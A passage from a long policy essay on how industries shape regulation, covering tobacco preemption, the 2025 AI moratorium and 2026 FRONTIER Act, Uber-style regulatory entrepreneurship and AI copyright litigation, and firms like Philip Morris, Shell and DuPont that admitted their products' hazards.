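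It is harder to say how much protection people lost because of these laws. Mowery and colleagues found an average of 35 local smoking ordinances in states with preemption and 81 in the others, but the numbers varied so widely within each group that the difference could have been due to chance. The gap in smoke-free workplaces was also not statistically significant, though only narrowly. Smokers in states with preemption were clearly less supportive of smoke-free rules, perhaps because they had never lived under them. Causation may also run the other way, since states where smoking is popular are more likely to preempt local bans and less likely to have cities that want them.

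Following the same state over time gives better evidence. In Louisiana, according to Chakraborty and colleagues, no locality passed a smoke-free workplace law during preemption, and 21 did after its repeal in 2006. In Illinois, the number rose from 2 during preemption to 27 afterwards. Nevada had none in either period, and New Jersey had 3 during preemption and 1 afterwards. Some states replaced preemption with a strong statewide law, which left their cities with less to do. Still, the statistical analysis of all the states found significantly less local activity during preemption.

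California shows why the strength of the state standard matters. Its 1994 Smoke-free Workplace Act limited cities' power to regulate smoking, but it also banned smoking in most indoor workplaces. Researchers later identified 16 loopholes in the Act, and by 2018 local governments had closed an average of six of them. Philip Morris financed Proposition 188, a ballot measure that would have replaced both the Act and the local ordinances with much weaker statewide rules. Voters rejected it by more than two to one in November 1994.

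### The moratorium of 2025

The campaign against state AI laws has moved from the states to Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI. General laws, such as those against fraud, would have stayed in force. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

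OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for preemption that March, and in June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the moratorium. Anthropic opposed the moratorium but accepted preemption in principle, provided a federal rule came first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the *New York Times* that a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal transparency standard that could then supersede state laws.

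Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected too. In the Senate, supporters tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money, then by shortening it to five years and exempting some laws, such as those protecting children. That compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Although some of the world's richest companies wanted the moratorium, its supporters had failed to persuade state leaders in either party.

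That November, Republican leaders looked for another bill that could carry the preemption language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered the annual defence bill, but Congress passed it without preemption.

### The executive order

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose part of their federal broadband funding, and he told other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. He also asked advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws but spare those on several subjects, including child safety and states' own purchases of AI.

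An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The funding threat is also legally weak, because Congress sets the conditions on federal money to states, and a president who adds new ones risks a lawsuit. But a state may weaken a law rather than risk money it has already planned to spend, so the order could have worked without being upheld in court.

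The task force began work in January 2026. In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's original AI discrimination law, which Trump had criticised in the order, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado replaced the law in May. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislators, but they had already postponed the law once, before Trump issued the order or xAI sued.

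Other states went ahead. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a transparency law for the most advanced models, about a week after the order. California's SB 53 took effect on schedule in January, and Illinois legislators passed a law that also requires outside audits. The order probably discouraged some bills that never became public, but it did not stop these states from regulating the largest developers.

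### Are conflicting state rules costly?

The companies mainly argue in public that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow and would favour large firms that can afford lawyers. They often mention that states considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but most bills fail. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures enacted in 38 states that year. Many dealt with narrow matters such as deepfakes or a state's own use of AI.

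Good estimates of the cost are scarce. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help fund, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. That figure covers privacy, not AI, and assumes that every state passes its own demanding law, so it is better read as a worst case than as a forecast.

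The rules for the most advanced models differ less than claimed. According to Bullock, the transparency requirements in New York and Illinois are substantially identical to California's. A developer can publish one safety framework for all three states. California normally allows 15 days to report a serious incident and New York 72 hours, but a company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. These laws do not conflict in the strict sense, because obeying one does not mean breaking another.

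The argument for national rules is stronger for smaller companies than for OpenAI or Google, and it is stronger for software that makes decisions about people. A start-up that sells a hiring tool in 20 states may have to deal with 20 definitions of an automated decision and several kinds of notice. Bills about the most advanced models, however, would not help these smaller companies.

The industry is also right that AI crosses state borders. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about training affects users in Texas who had no vote in California. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law with very similar effects, a ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Congress can pass a law to limit one state's influence over the others, but until it does, the Constitution leaves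 states considerable freedom.

Bullock makes a better case for federal rules. Illinois will require audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but the developer pays the auditor, and the law does not clearly authorise the state to write detailed rules, so auditors could compete to be the least demanding. California's law has a related weakness, because xAI can satisfy it with a brief, general safety framework. A federal agency could set minimum standards, license auditors and remove the bad ones. It would need years to build the expertise to do this, which is a reason to start before a crisis.

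All of this supports a federal law, but not necessarily the removal of state laws. Congress could build a capable agency and still let states go further. Companies would then still face some of the variation in state laws that they complain about, and legislators would have less to offer them in return for their support. Serious federal proposals now combine a standard with preemption more to win that support than to meet any technical need.

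### The bills of 2026

The politics changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using a related model, Fable 5. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone. The government had improvised with powers meant for other purposes, and people could agree that this was a poor approach even if they disagreed about the danger.

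Two members of the House had released a possible replacement in early June, a draft called the Great American AI Act. They were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had favoured more oversight. The draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to independent assessment, and would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal AI testing centre. In return, it would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

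The phrase that defined those laws, "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", might cover more than it appears to. Bullock argues that judges would consider what a state law does as well as its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an earlier California meat rule, which banned sales of pork from certain sick or injured animals, because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, a subject reserved for federal law. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law that a developer can obey only by retraining its model might count as regulating development.

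Bullock concluded that the draft would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, a California law on disclosing training data and Colorado's new AI law. It might also override some state laws protecting children from chatbots. The draft would also have blocked new state laws in the years when the technology was likely to change most. He judged it the best federal safety framework so far, but thought enacting it as written would do more harm than good.

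A lawyer for the consumer group Public Citizen called the Obernolte-Trahan draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in the group's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The same article reports that many in the industry favoured it.

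The sponsors rewrote the part on advanced models over seven weeks and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees. The bill preempts state rules only on the subjects it regulates itself, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It preserves general laws, rules on how businesses use AI, and laws protecting minors.

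Its federal duties are substantial. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when it releases one, and report serious incidents.
- A company with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit.
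- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, it must retain a licensed verifier that can inspect unredacted records at any time.

Fines under these rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could bring a $30 million fine, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on new findings. State attorneys general could help enforce most of the rules. The rules would set a federal standard that is stricter in several respects than the state laws it would displace.

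The bill would also protect developers. Federal officials could restrict an advanced model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only by using the emergency power, and the company could challenge the order before a judge. Anthropic had no such process in June. A developer could therefore have good reasons to support the bill even if it expected to spend more on compliance.

Parts of the preemption clause still need work. The bill gives the government 180 days to write its main rules, and if preemption begins sooner, there could be a period when neither state nor federal rules fully apply. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The summary also describes the clause as a ban on "new" state obligations but lists SB 53, which is already in force, as a target, so courts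 might have to decide whether existing laws survive. As in *Cipollone*, they might also have to decide whether a jury can hold a developer liable for failing to warn, although the bill's protection for general laws should make a preemption defence harder.

The narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now calls the bill the best proposal so far, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The same office's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quotes about a dozen supporters, including Bullock and Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before. None of them speaks for an AI developer, but that does not show that developers oppose the bill, because a sponsor might have left them out to make it look independent.

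The 2025 moratorium resembles the tobacco strategy more closely than the FRONTIER Act does. It would have taken power from the governments most willing to regulate, and offered the public less in exchange than even the weak state smoking laws did. But its supporters asked for it openly, and they may well have been sincere in saying they wanted to avoid the cost of complying with many different laws. Nobody has found a statement from an AI company comparable to Merlo's warning about cigarette sales.

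### After the midterms

Congress passed no preemption law before the November 2026 elections. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing by then was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. If both houses don't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

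Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January and are preparing many AI bills. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan argues that Democrats cannot wait for the next presidential election. Hashim expects a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act within months, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models and even narrower preemption. He also expects AI companies to soften their opposition because they don't want to antagonise the new majority.

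Trump would still have to sign it. Hashim estimated the morning after the election that Democrats could end up with 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. If they all voted together, they would need only four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to override a veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto threat as a chance to pass lighter rules that address the main concerns.

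Preemption is the obvious thing for Democrats to offer in that negotiation, since they want federal safety rules and the White House has wanted preemption for more than a year. Democrats could limit it to the subjects the new law covers, delay it until the federal rules are working, and give it an end date. An end date alone would be weak protection, as Congress showed with cigarette advertising after 1969.

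## Deploying first and changing the law afterwards

A company that lobbies for preemption gains nothing until the legislature votes. Some companies instead launch a product of doubtful legality, sign up customers quickly, and negotiate with the government once a ban would upset many people. Barry and Pollman's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2016) studies this strategy in companies such as Uber, Airbnb and Tesla. It counts a company as a regulatory entrepreneur only if the company enters a business planning to get the law changed. Carmakers that lobby against fuel standards don't qualify, because they are protecting a business that is already legal. Google qualified when it began developing driverless cars, although its search engine needed no change in the law.

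### Which companies can do it

The strategy requires many users, a way to reach them, and a product they care about. Software suits it because an extra user costs almost nothing and an app can direct each one to their own representative. Barry and Pollman add that it helps to have some rich users and some with a sympathetic story. They cite studies which found that American laws seldom change, and do so most readily when high earners want them to. This usually protects existing rules, but once people use a product every day, politicians have to justify taking it away.

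The type of law matters too. A company can treat a modest fine as a running cost, but few executives will risk prison. City and state rules are easier to change than national ones, because a company can start in the friendliest places and use each success to put pressure on the next. TikTok found Congress much harder to persuade. In March 2024 it used its app to urge people to phone their representatives about a bill to force its sale, and a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day.

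Federal judges serve for life, so they have even less reason to fear a company's users. Napster, a music-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both went bankrupt after losing copyright cases in federal court. The makers of video recorders won their case in the Supreme Court in 1984, though most of the justices had at first leaned against them.

Investors have understood for years the value of moving before regulators do. In 2013 Marc Andreessen, who later helped fund Leading the Future, relayed a lawyer's advice about bitcoin. The lawyer expected regulators to fight over who should regulate it, and said the investors' job was to "sneak through the fight".

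### How Uber did it

Uber started in San Francisco in 2010. Regulators soon ordered it to stop, but it kept operating, arguing that it was a technology company rather than a taxi firm. To grow, it then cut fares by a quarter in San Francisco and Los Angeles and paid drivers the difference.

Uber turned to those passengers for help when officials objected. After Virginia ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds wrote to complain. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the motor vehicle department not to interfere with Uber's drivers. Weeks later, the state granted a temporary permit that Uber's lobbyists had proposed.

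In 2015 Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, wanted to limit Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed a 25-minute wait for a car and led users to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

California then created a legal category for "transportation network companies" in 2013. These companies had to carry insurance and check drivers' backgrounds but faced no limit on the number of cars. Nearly every other state adopted something similar within about four years. According to Barry and Pollman, Uber often pushed for less insurance and looser background checks than regulators wanted. Customers who signed a petition to keep the app were not necessarily asking for these weaker requirements.

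The strategy failed with voters in Austin, Texas. The city required fingerprint checks for drivers, and Uber and its rival Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace the rule. They lost by 56 to 44 percent in May 2016, and both left the city. They returned a year later, after the Texas legislature overrode local rules on ride-hailing.

Paris resisted Uber for longer. When a French law banned UberPop, a service that used drivers without professional licences, Uber kept it running and paid the drivers' fines. The police detained two Uber executives in June 2015, and the company suspended the service within days, which is consistent with the threat of prison deterring executives more than fines do. In New York, the city council capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018, so Uber's 2015 victory there had protected its growth for only three years.

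### Training on copyrighted works

AI developers copied enormous numbers of books and articles to train their models, mostly without asking the owners. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and *The New York Times* sued it in December 2023. By the end of 2025, copyright owners had filed more than 70 suits against AI companies, according to the Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*. No American appeals court ruled on AI training until September 2026, when hundreds of millions of people were already using the products.

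Some of the companies had considered the political consequences. In 2025 a court unsealed internal Meta messages about LibGen, a collection of pirated books. One manager wrote that if Meta licensed a single book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy". In another document, staff worried that press coverage of Meta using a dataset it knew was pirated might "undermine our negotiating position with regulators". Lawyers for the writers suing Meta chose these lines, and the first could be ordinary legal caution. The second shows that Meta expected to negotiate over the rules and thought publicity about its sources could hurt its position.

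The "fair use strategy" is named after fair use, a rule of American law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, especially whether it transforms the work into something new; the nature of the original; how much the user copied; and the effect on the original's market. Developers argue that a model learns patterns from books and does not replace them.

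In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco largely accepted this, but they disagreed about whether AI would harm the market for books. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about "training schoolchildren to write well". Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm, but he worried that AI could "flood the market" and weaken the incentive to write, according to PYMNTS. The Meta case has continued over a narrower question, with the authors seeking to add a claim that Meta distributed pirated books through torrent software, which can upload pieces of a file to other people while it downloads, the law firm McKool Smith reports.

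Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, and a judge approved the deal in July 2026 (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). It is the largest known settlement of an American copyright case, and the judge rejected arguments that it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $72 billion for that many books, so Anthropic had good reason to settle even though the court had ruled for it on training.

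The settlement cost Anthropic much more than the lawful alternative would have. Alsup had held that the company could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. At $30 a copy, the books in the settlement would have cost about $14 million, plus the scanning. But Anthropic could easily afford the settlement. In the week it disclosed the deal, it announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors. It also did not have to withdraw any model.

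Ross Intelligence, a small legal search company, fared worse. It had trained its system on questions built from headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters' staff write for its Westlaw service. Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, and lost in the Third Circuit on 29 September 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that the court considered the purpose of the training. Ross had used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, as Westlaw does, and wanted to replace Westlaw. It could have written its questions from the roughly ten million free judicial opinions it already had, but it used the headnotes because they were easier. The court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

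The court stressed that Ross's system did not generate text, so the ruling does not settle the cases against chatbots. Copyright lawyers still expect to test the ruling's reasoning in those cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A developer whose model has many uses can more easily deny that it is replacing any one source.

The largest test is the *Times* case, in which news publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works. If all of them qualified for the usual statutory minimum of $750, OpenAI would owe about $8.1 billion. In its October brief, OpenAI said its expert had found only 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)). That is good evidence that people rarely use ChatGPT to read copied articles word for word, but it doesn't address Chhabria's worry about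 a flooded market. The publishers also object to ChatGPT looking up their articles to answer questions, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The judge had not ruled by early November.

### Asking for help from the government

Uber's strategy depended on its customers, whereas AI companies in the copyright dispute have relied more on governments. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz came close to arguing that the AI industry had grown too big to ban. It told the US Copyright Office that investors had put billions of dollars into AI on the understanding that copying copyrighted work to train models was legal, and that liability could kill or badly hamper the technology.

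In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect American developers' "freedom to learn" from copyrighted material. It wrote that if Chinese companies could use such material and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google also asked for favourable copyright rules that month. In the United States the companies have mostly tried to preserve their reading of the existing law, since a win in court would make a new statute unnecessary. British law is less flexible, and OpenAI asked for a broad new exception for training in Britain. The British government had proposed an exception that would let copyright owners opt out, but backed away from it after musicians and writers protested.

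The US Justice Department has since sided with the companies in court, telling the judge in the *Times* case that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

OpenAI published extracts from that brief and 19 others on 30 October 2026. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) lists the filers, who include library associations, the American Council of the Blind, a musician, a comedian, CCIA and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI. Political scientists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", because both groups supported limits on alcohol sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers for profit. Barry and Pollman think regulatory entrepreneurs succeed partly by finding sympathetic people to represent their cause.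 But libraries and digital rights groups defended fair use long before ChatGPT, and nothing indicates that OpenAI recruited them.

OpenAI left out the opposing briefs and the Wikimedia Foundation's brief, which supported neither side. The foundation thought that training was probably fair use, but that reproducing web pages in answers probably was not.

### Driverless cars and gas turbines

Google tested driverless cars on California's roads before the state had any law about them, then lobbied for laws that would let it continue. Nevada passed the first such law in 2011. Other companies could then apply for permits, and most did. In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without the required permit, arguing that they needed a human driver and so did not count as autonomous. California cancelled the registrations of 16 cars within a week. The state had only a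 few cars to stop, and Uber had no large group of passengers to complain on its behalf.

Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities, mostly under state permits. The worst setback came when Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, concealed details of a crash from regulators. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service.

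Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, before the local grid could supply all the power it needed. To run it, xAI brought in gas turbines before it had an air pollution permit. Local officials at first said that turbines on the site for less than a year did not need one, which the Southern Environmental Law Center disputed. In spring 2025 the Law Center photographed 35 turbines there, while xAI had applied for permission to run 15. The county approved those 15 that July.

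An Uber passenger chooses the service and gets a ride, but people living near xAI's turbines had no say in the decision to run them and breathed the exhaust whether or not they used the company's chatbot. Barry and Pollman warn that a product's popularity is weak evidence that it is good for society if much of the harm falls on other people.

### Chatbots for teenagers

Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, opened to the public in 2022 and accepted users from the age of 13. Federal law limited the data companies could collect from younger children, but hardly any rules covered what a chatbot could say to a teenager. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, which advises parents on technology, 72 percent of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion.

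California responded that October with a law that requires companion chatbots to remind minors that they are talking to software. It also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day because he feared it could amount to a ban for minors, and said that teenagers had to learn to use AI safely. His concern is reasonable, but it also shows how early deployment can change the debate. In 2022 legislators could have asked whether to allow such products for children at all, but by 2025 they had to consider taking away products that children already used.

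Even so, Character.AI had not grown too big to restrict. It ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, after bereaved families sued it. Adults' attachment to chatbots may be harder to overcome. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it brought the model back for paying customers within days.

### How this differs from a doubt campaign

Early deployment differs from a doubt campaign in that it changes what people would lose if the government banned a product, rather than what they believe about it. New Yorkers could think Uber made traffic worse and still sign its petition. Similarly, someone who disapproves of training AI on pirated books may still use a chatbot every day.

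The cigarette makers did have customers who depended on their product, through addiction. But they had sold cigarettes legally for decades, and their problem was new evidence about the product. Uber's problem was that its service was subject to rules written before it existed. Uber did not need to dispute any science or agree on a position with its competitors.

The two strategies can also support each other, because a company that hides a harm gains time to grow. If the states suing OpenAI prove that executives suppressed warnings while ChatGPT was gaining users, the company will have used both. Early deployment is easier to detect because launch dates, permit applications and orders to stop are usually public.

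### Old rules that deserved to change

New products often reach the market before laws are updated to cover them, and a company that asked permission for everything might never launch. Taxi rules are the best example of a law that needed outside pressure to change. New York had about 12,000 taxi licences and added only around 1,000 in 75 years, although many people outside Manhattan struggled to find a cab. Licence owners gained a lot from the shortage, while each passenger lost too little to organise against it. Uber added almost 12,000 cars there in four years.

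Google set a precedent in copyright when it began scanning library books in 2004 without asking their authors, who sued the next year. In 2015 an appeals court held that its searchable index was fair use. Readers would probably have waited much longer for the index if Google had needed every author's consent. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, similarly argues that licensing content for AI at the scale of the internet is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, replies that a healthy market for training licences already exists. Both may be right, since OpenAI can sign a contract with a large newspaper group but not with everyone who has ever written a web page.

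Still, the taxi argument fits copyright poorly. Most authors lose too little to justify suing an AI developer alone, while the developer gains a great deal, so authors are more like the taxi passengers than the licence owners. A company that gets a bad law changed may also change only the part that affects it. New Jersey let Tesla sell cars directly to customers, but limited it to four dealerships and wrote the law so that essentially no other carmaker qualified.

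### Lawful experiment or knowing violation

Barry and Pollman concede that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is deliberately breaking the law. Openness is a good sign that it is not doing so. Google, for example, announced that it was scanning books, which gave authors the chance to sue. Uber instead used a program called Greyball to show false information to officials trying to catch its drivers, as *The New York Times* revealed in 2017. Uber said the program also protected drivers from people who might attack them, but a company confident that its service is legal has little reason to hide it from inspectors.

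A company's response to a refusal is also informative, because a company that honestly thinks the refusal is wrong can ask a court to decide. Ross's staff tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke the terms of use, and one of them posed as a lawyer in solo practice. Thomson Reuters also said that it refused Ross a licence and that Ross then got the headnotes through a contractor (Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*).

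Lawyers disagree about how much such knowledge should count in a copyright case. The Copyright Alliance wants the deliberate use of pirated sources to weigh heavily against fair use. Sag would consider it only when assessing the effect on the market. The Third Circuit said that, to whatever extent good faith still matters, Ross's conduct counted against it. The Copyright Alliance has the better argument on incentives, because otherwise a developer that bought its books would be at a disadvantage to one that pirated them.

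A company's freedom to experiment should depend on the type of harm it could cause. Authors can recover money years later, as those who sued Anthropic did, but money cannot undo the effects of polluted air or of a chatbot that encourages a suicidal child. There is a much stronger case for requiring permission before deployment when a product could cause irreversible harm.

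## Companies that admitted their products' hazards while selling them

A government can require permission for a dangerous product only if it knows about the danger. Companies often hide the danger, but AI developers frequently announce it. Other companies have in the past warned about their own products while continuing to sell them, and several gained from doing so.

### Philip Morris accepts the science

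Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, admitted the hazards of smoking in stages. In 1997 it conceded to a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". On a website launched in October 1999, it reported an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases, but didn't say whether it shared that view, according to California Healthline's *PHILIP MORRIS*. A year later it accepted the evidence as valid, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A cigarettemaker's admission* (2000).

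The Surgeon General had already reached the same conclusion about lung cancer in 1964. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) reports that tobacco companies had believed nicotine was addictive since the 1960s. They avoided calling it addictive because, according to a Tobacco Institute memo, they could not defend smoking as "free choice" if the smoker was addicted.

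By 1999 denial had become expensive. The year before, the main cigarette makers had agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, and the federal government filed its racketeering suit a few weeks before the website appeared. Philip Morris argued in that case that a court could find it liable only if it was likely to commit fraud again, and that the website ruled this out. Judge Gladys Kessler rejected the argument in 2006. The admission was more useful against lawsuits from future customers, since anyone who started smoking after reading it could hardly claim that the company had hidden the risk. But people who were already ill could now cite the company's own website as evidence that cigarettes cause disease.

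Philip Morris also wanted to be trusted again. It announced a $100 million image campaign along with the website, and Elias and colleagues put its eventual spending at $250 million. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, a study of internal files, found that the company's bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. According to Myers (2000), in a *Statement* for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an executive told the World Health Organization in October 2000 that smoking was addictive and caused lung cancer, but still denied that the company was responsible for the resulting deaths.

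The company then supported regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which the industry had fought in court. Congress passed a law authorising it in 2009. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, describe the law as a deal between health groups and Philip Morris. It allowed the FDA to reduce nicotine, though not to zero, and banned many flavourings but not menthol. Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market without approval, while most later products needed it. This suited Philip Morris, the market leader, and competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

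Federal oversight could also make cigarettes look safer than they were. According to UCSF (2005), Philip Morris's market research found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. In a 1998 legal paper, the company had proposed making the government responsible for keeping smokers informed of the risks. But a law can benefit the largest seller and still protect the public. Before 2009 the FDA had no general authority over cigarettes, so the compromise was probably better than waiting for a law that Philip Morris disliked.

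Admitting the danger of cigarettes also helps sell their replacements. Philip Morris and British American Tobacco now describe the harm from cigarettes while promoting newer products as safer (Quintana and Roa's *Tobacco industry now openly admits* (2019)). By October 2026, "smoke-free" products brought in more than 40 percent of revenue at Philip Morris International, which separated from the American business in 2008 (El Plural's *Philip Morris supera los 11.400 millones en ingresos* (2026)). The company still sold cigarettes, which an investor site credited with its growth that quarter (Insider Monkey's *Philip Morris (PM) Passed 40% Smoke-Free Revenue, but Cigarettes Did the Growing*).

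The company also chose which causes of addiction to admit. In public it emphasised nicotine, while its scientists privately concluded that smokers' psychology, friends and surroundings mattered too. Elias and colleagues note that those surroundings include the industry's own advertising. A company that blames addiction on nicotine can sell a cleaner way to take it, but accepting the wider explanation would require it to change its marketing.

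### Shell's film

In 1991 the oil company Shell made *Climate of Concern*, a 28-minute film intended mainly for schools and universities. In it, Shell warned that burning fossil fuels could bring extreme weather, floods, famines and climate refugees, Grist reports. The company also told viewers that "a uniquely broad consensus of scientists" backed the science, according to De Correspondent, the Dutch news site that rediscovered the film.

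Shell's public warning was clear, but it repeated what the company's own staff and outside scientists already thought. Shell had described the danger in a confidential report in 1986 (NPO's *Shell we talk about climate change?*), and the United Nations' climate panel had published its first assessment in 1990. ExxonMobil, by contrast, dismissed projections much like the ones its own researchers had made.

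Shell's later conduct did not match the film. It invested heavily in tar sands, an especially polluting source of oil, and lobbied against climate action. Until 1998 it also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that disputed the science and opposed binding emissions cuts. That year its planners imagined a violent storm on the American East Coast that would turn young people into activists and lead to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies. Scientific American's *Shell Grappled with Climate Change 20 Years Ago, Documents Show* notes that Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, only two years off the date they had imagined. In 2015 Mark Moody-Stuart, a former head of the company, called it "distressing" that Shell and other oil companies had made so little progress.

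Shell gained little obvious benefit from the film in 1991, but has since used it to defend itself. Shell (2025) cited the film as evidence of its openness when answering accusations of climate disinformation, and said that it "did not have unique knowledge about climate change". This resembles the tobacco industry's argument that everyone knew, though Shell has a better case for it because it had told people. But the film also proves that Shell understood the danger, and its honesty in 1991 does not excuse any misleading statements it made later.

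### DuPont's promise

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont responded by promising to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment" (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

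The promise was unusual because it named a condition for leaving the business. But DuPont did not define "credible" or "significant", and it kept the decision for itself. It also asked lawmakers to wait two or three years for research and warned that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans. In 1980 it helped set up a trade group to fight further rules. When new estimates in the early 1980s cut the expected ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, it stopped funding its search for substitutes. The scientific evidence had weakened, so the decision was not simply denial, but it left DuPont less prepared when the evidence grew stronger again.

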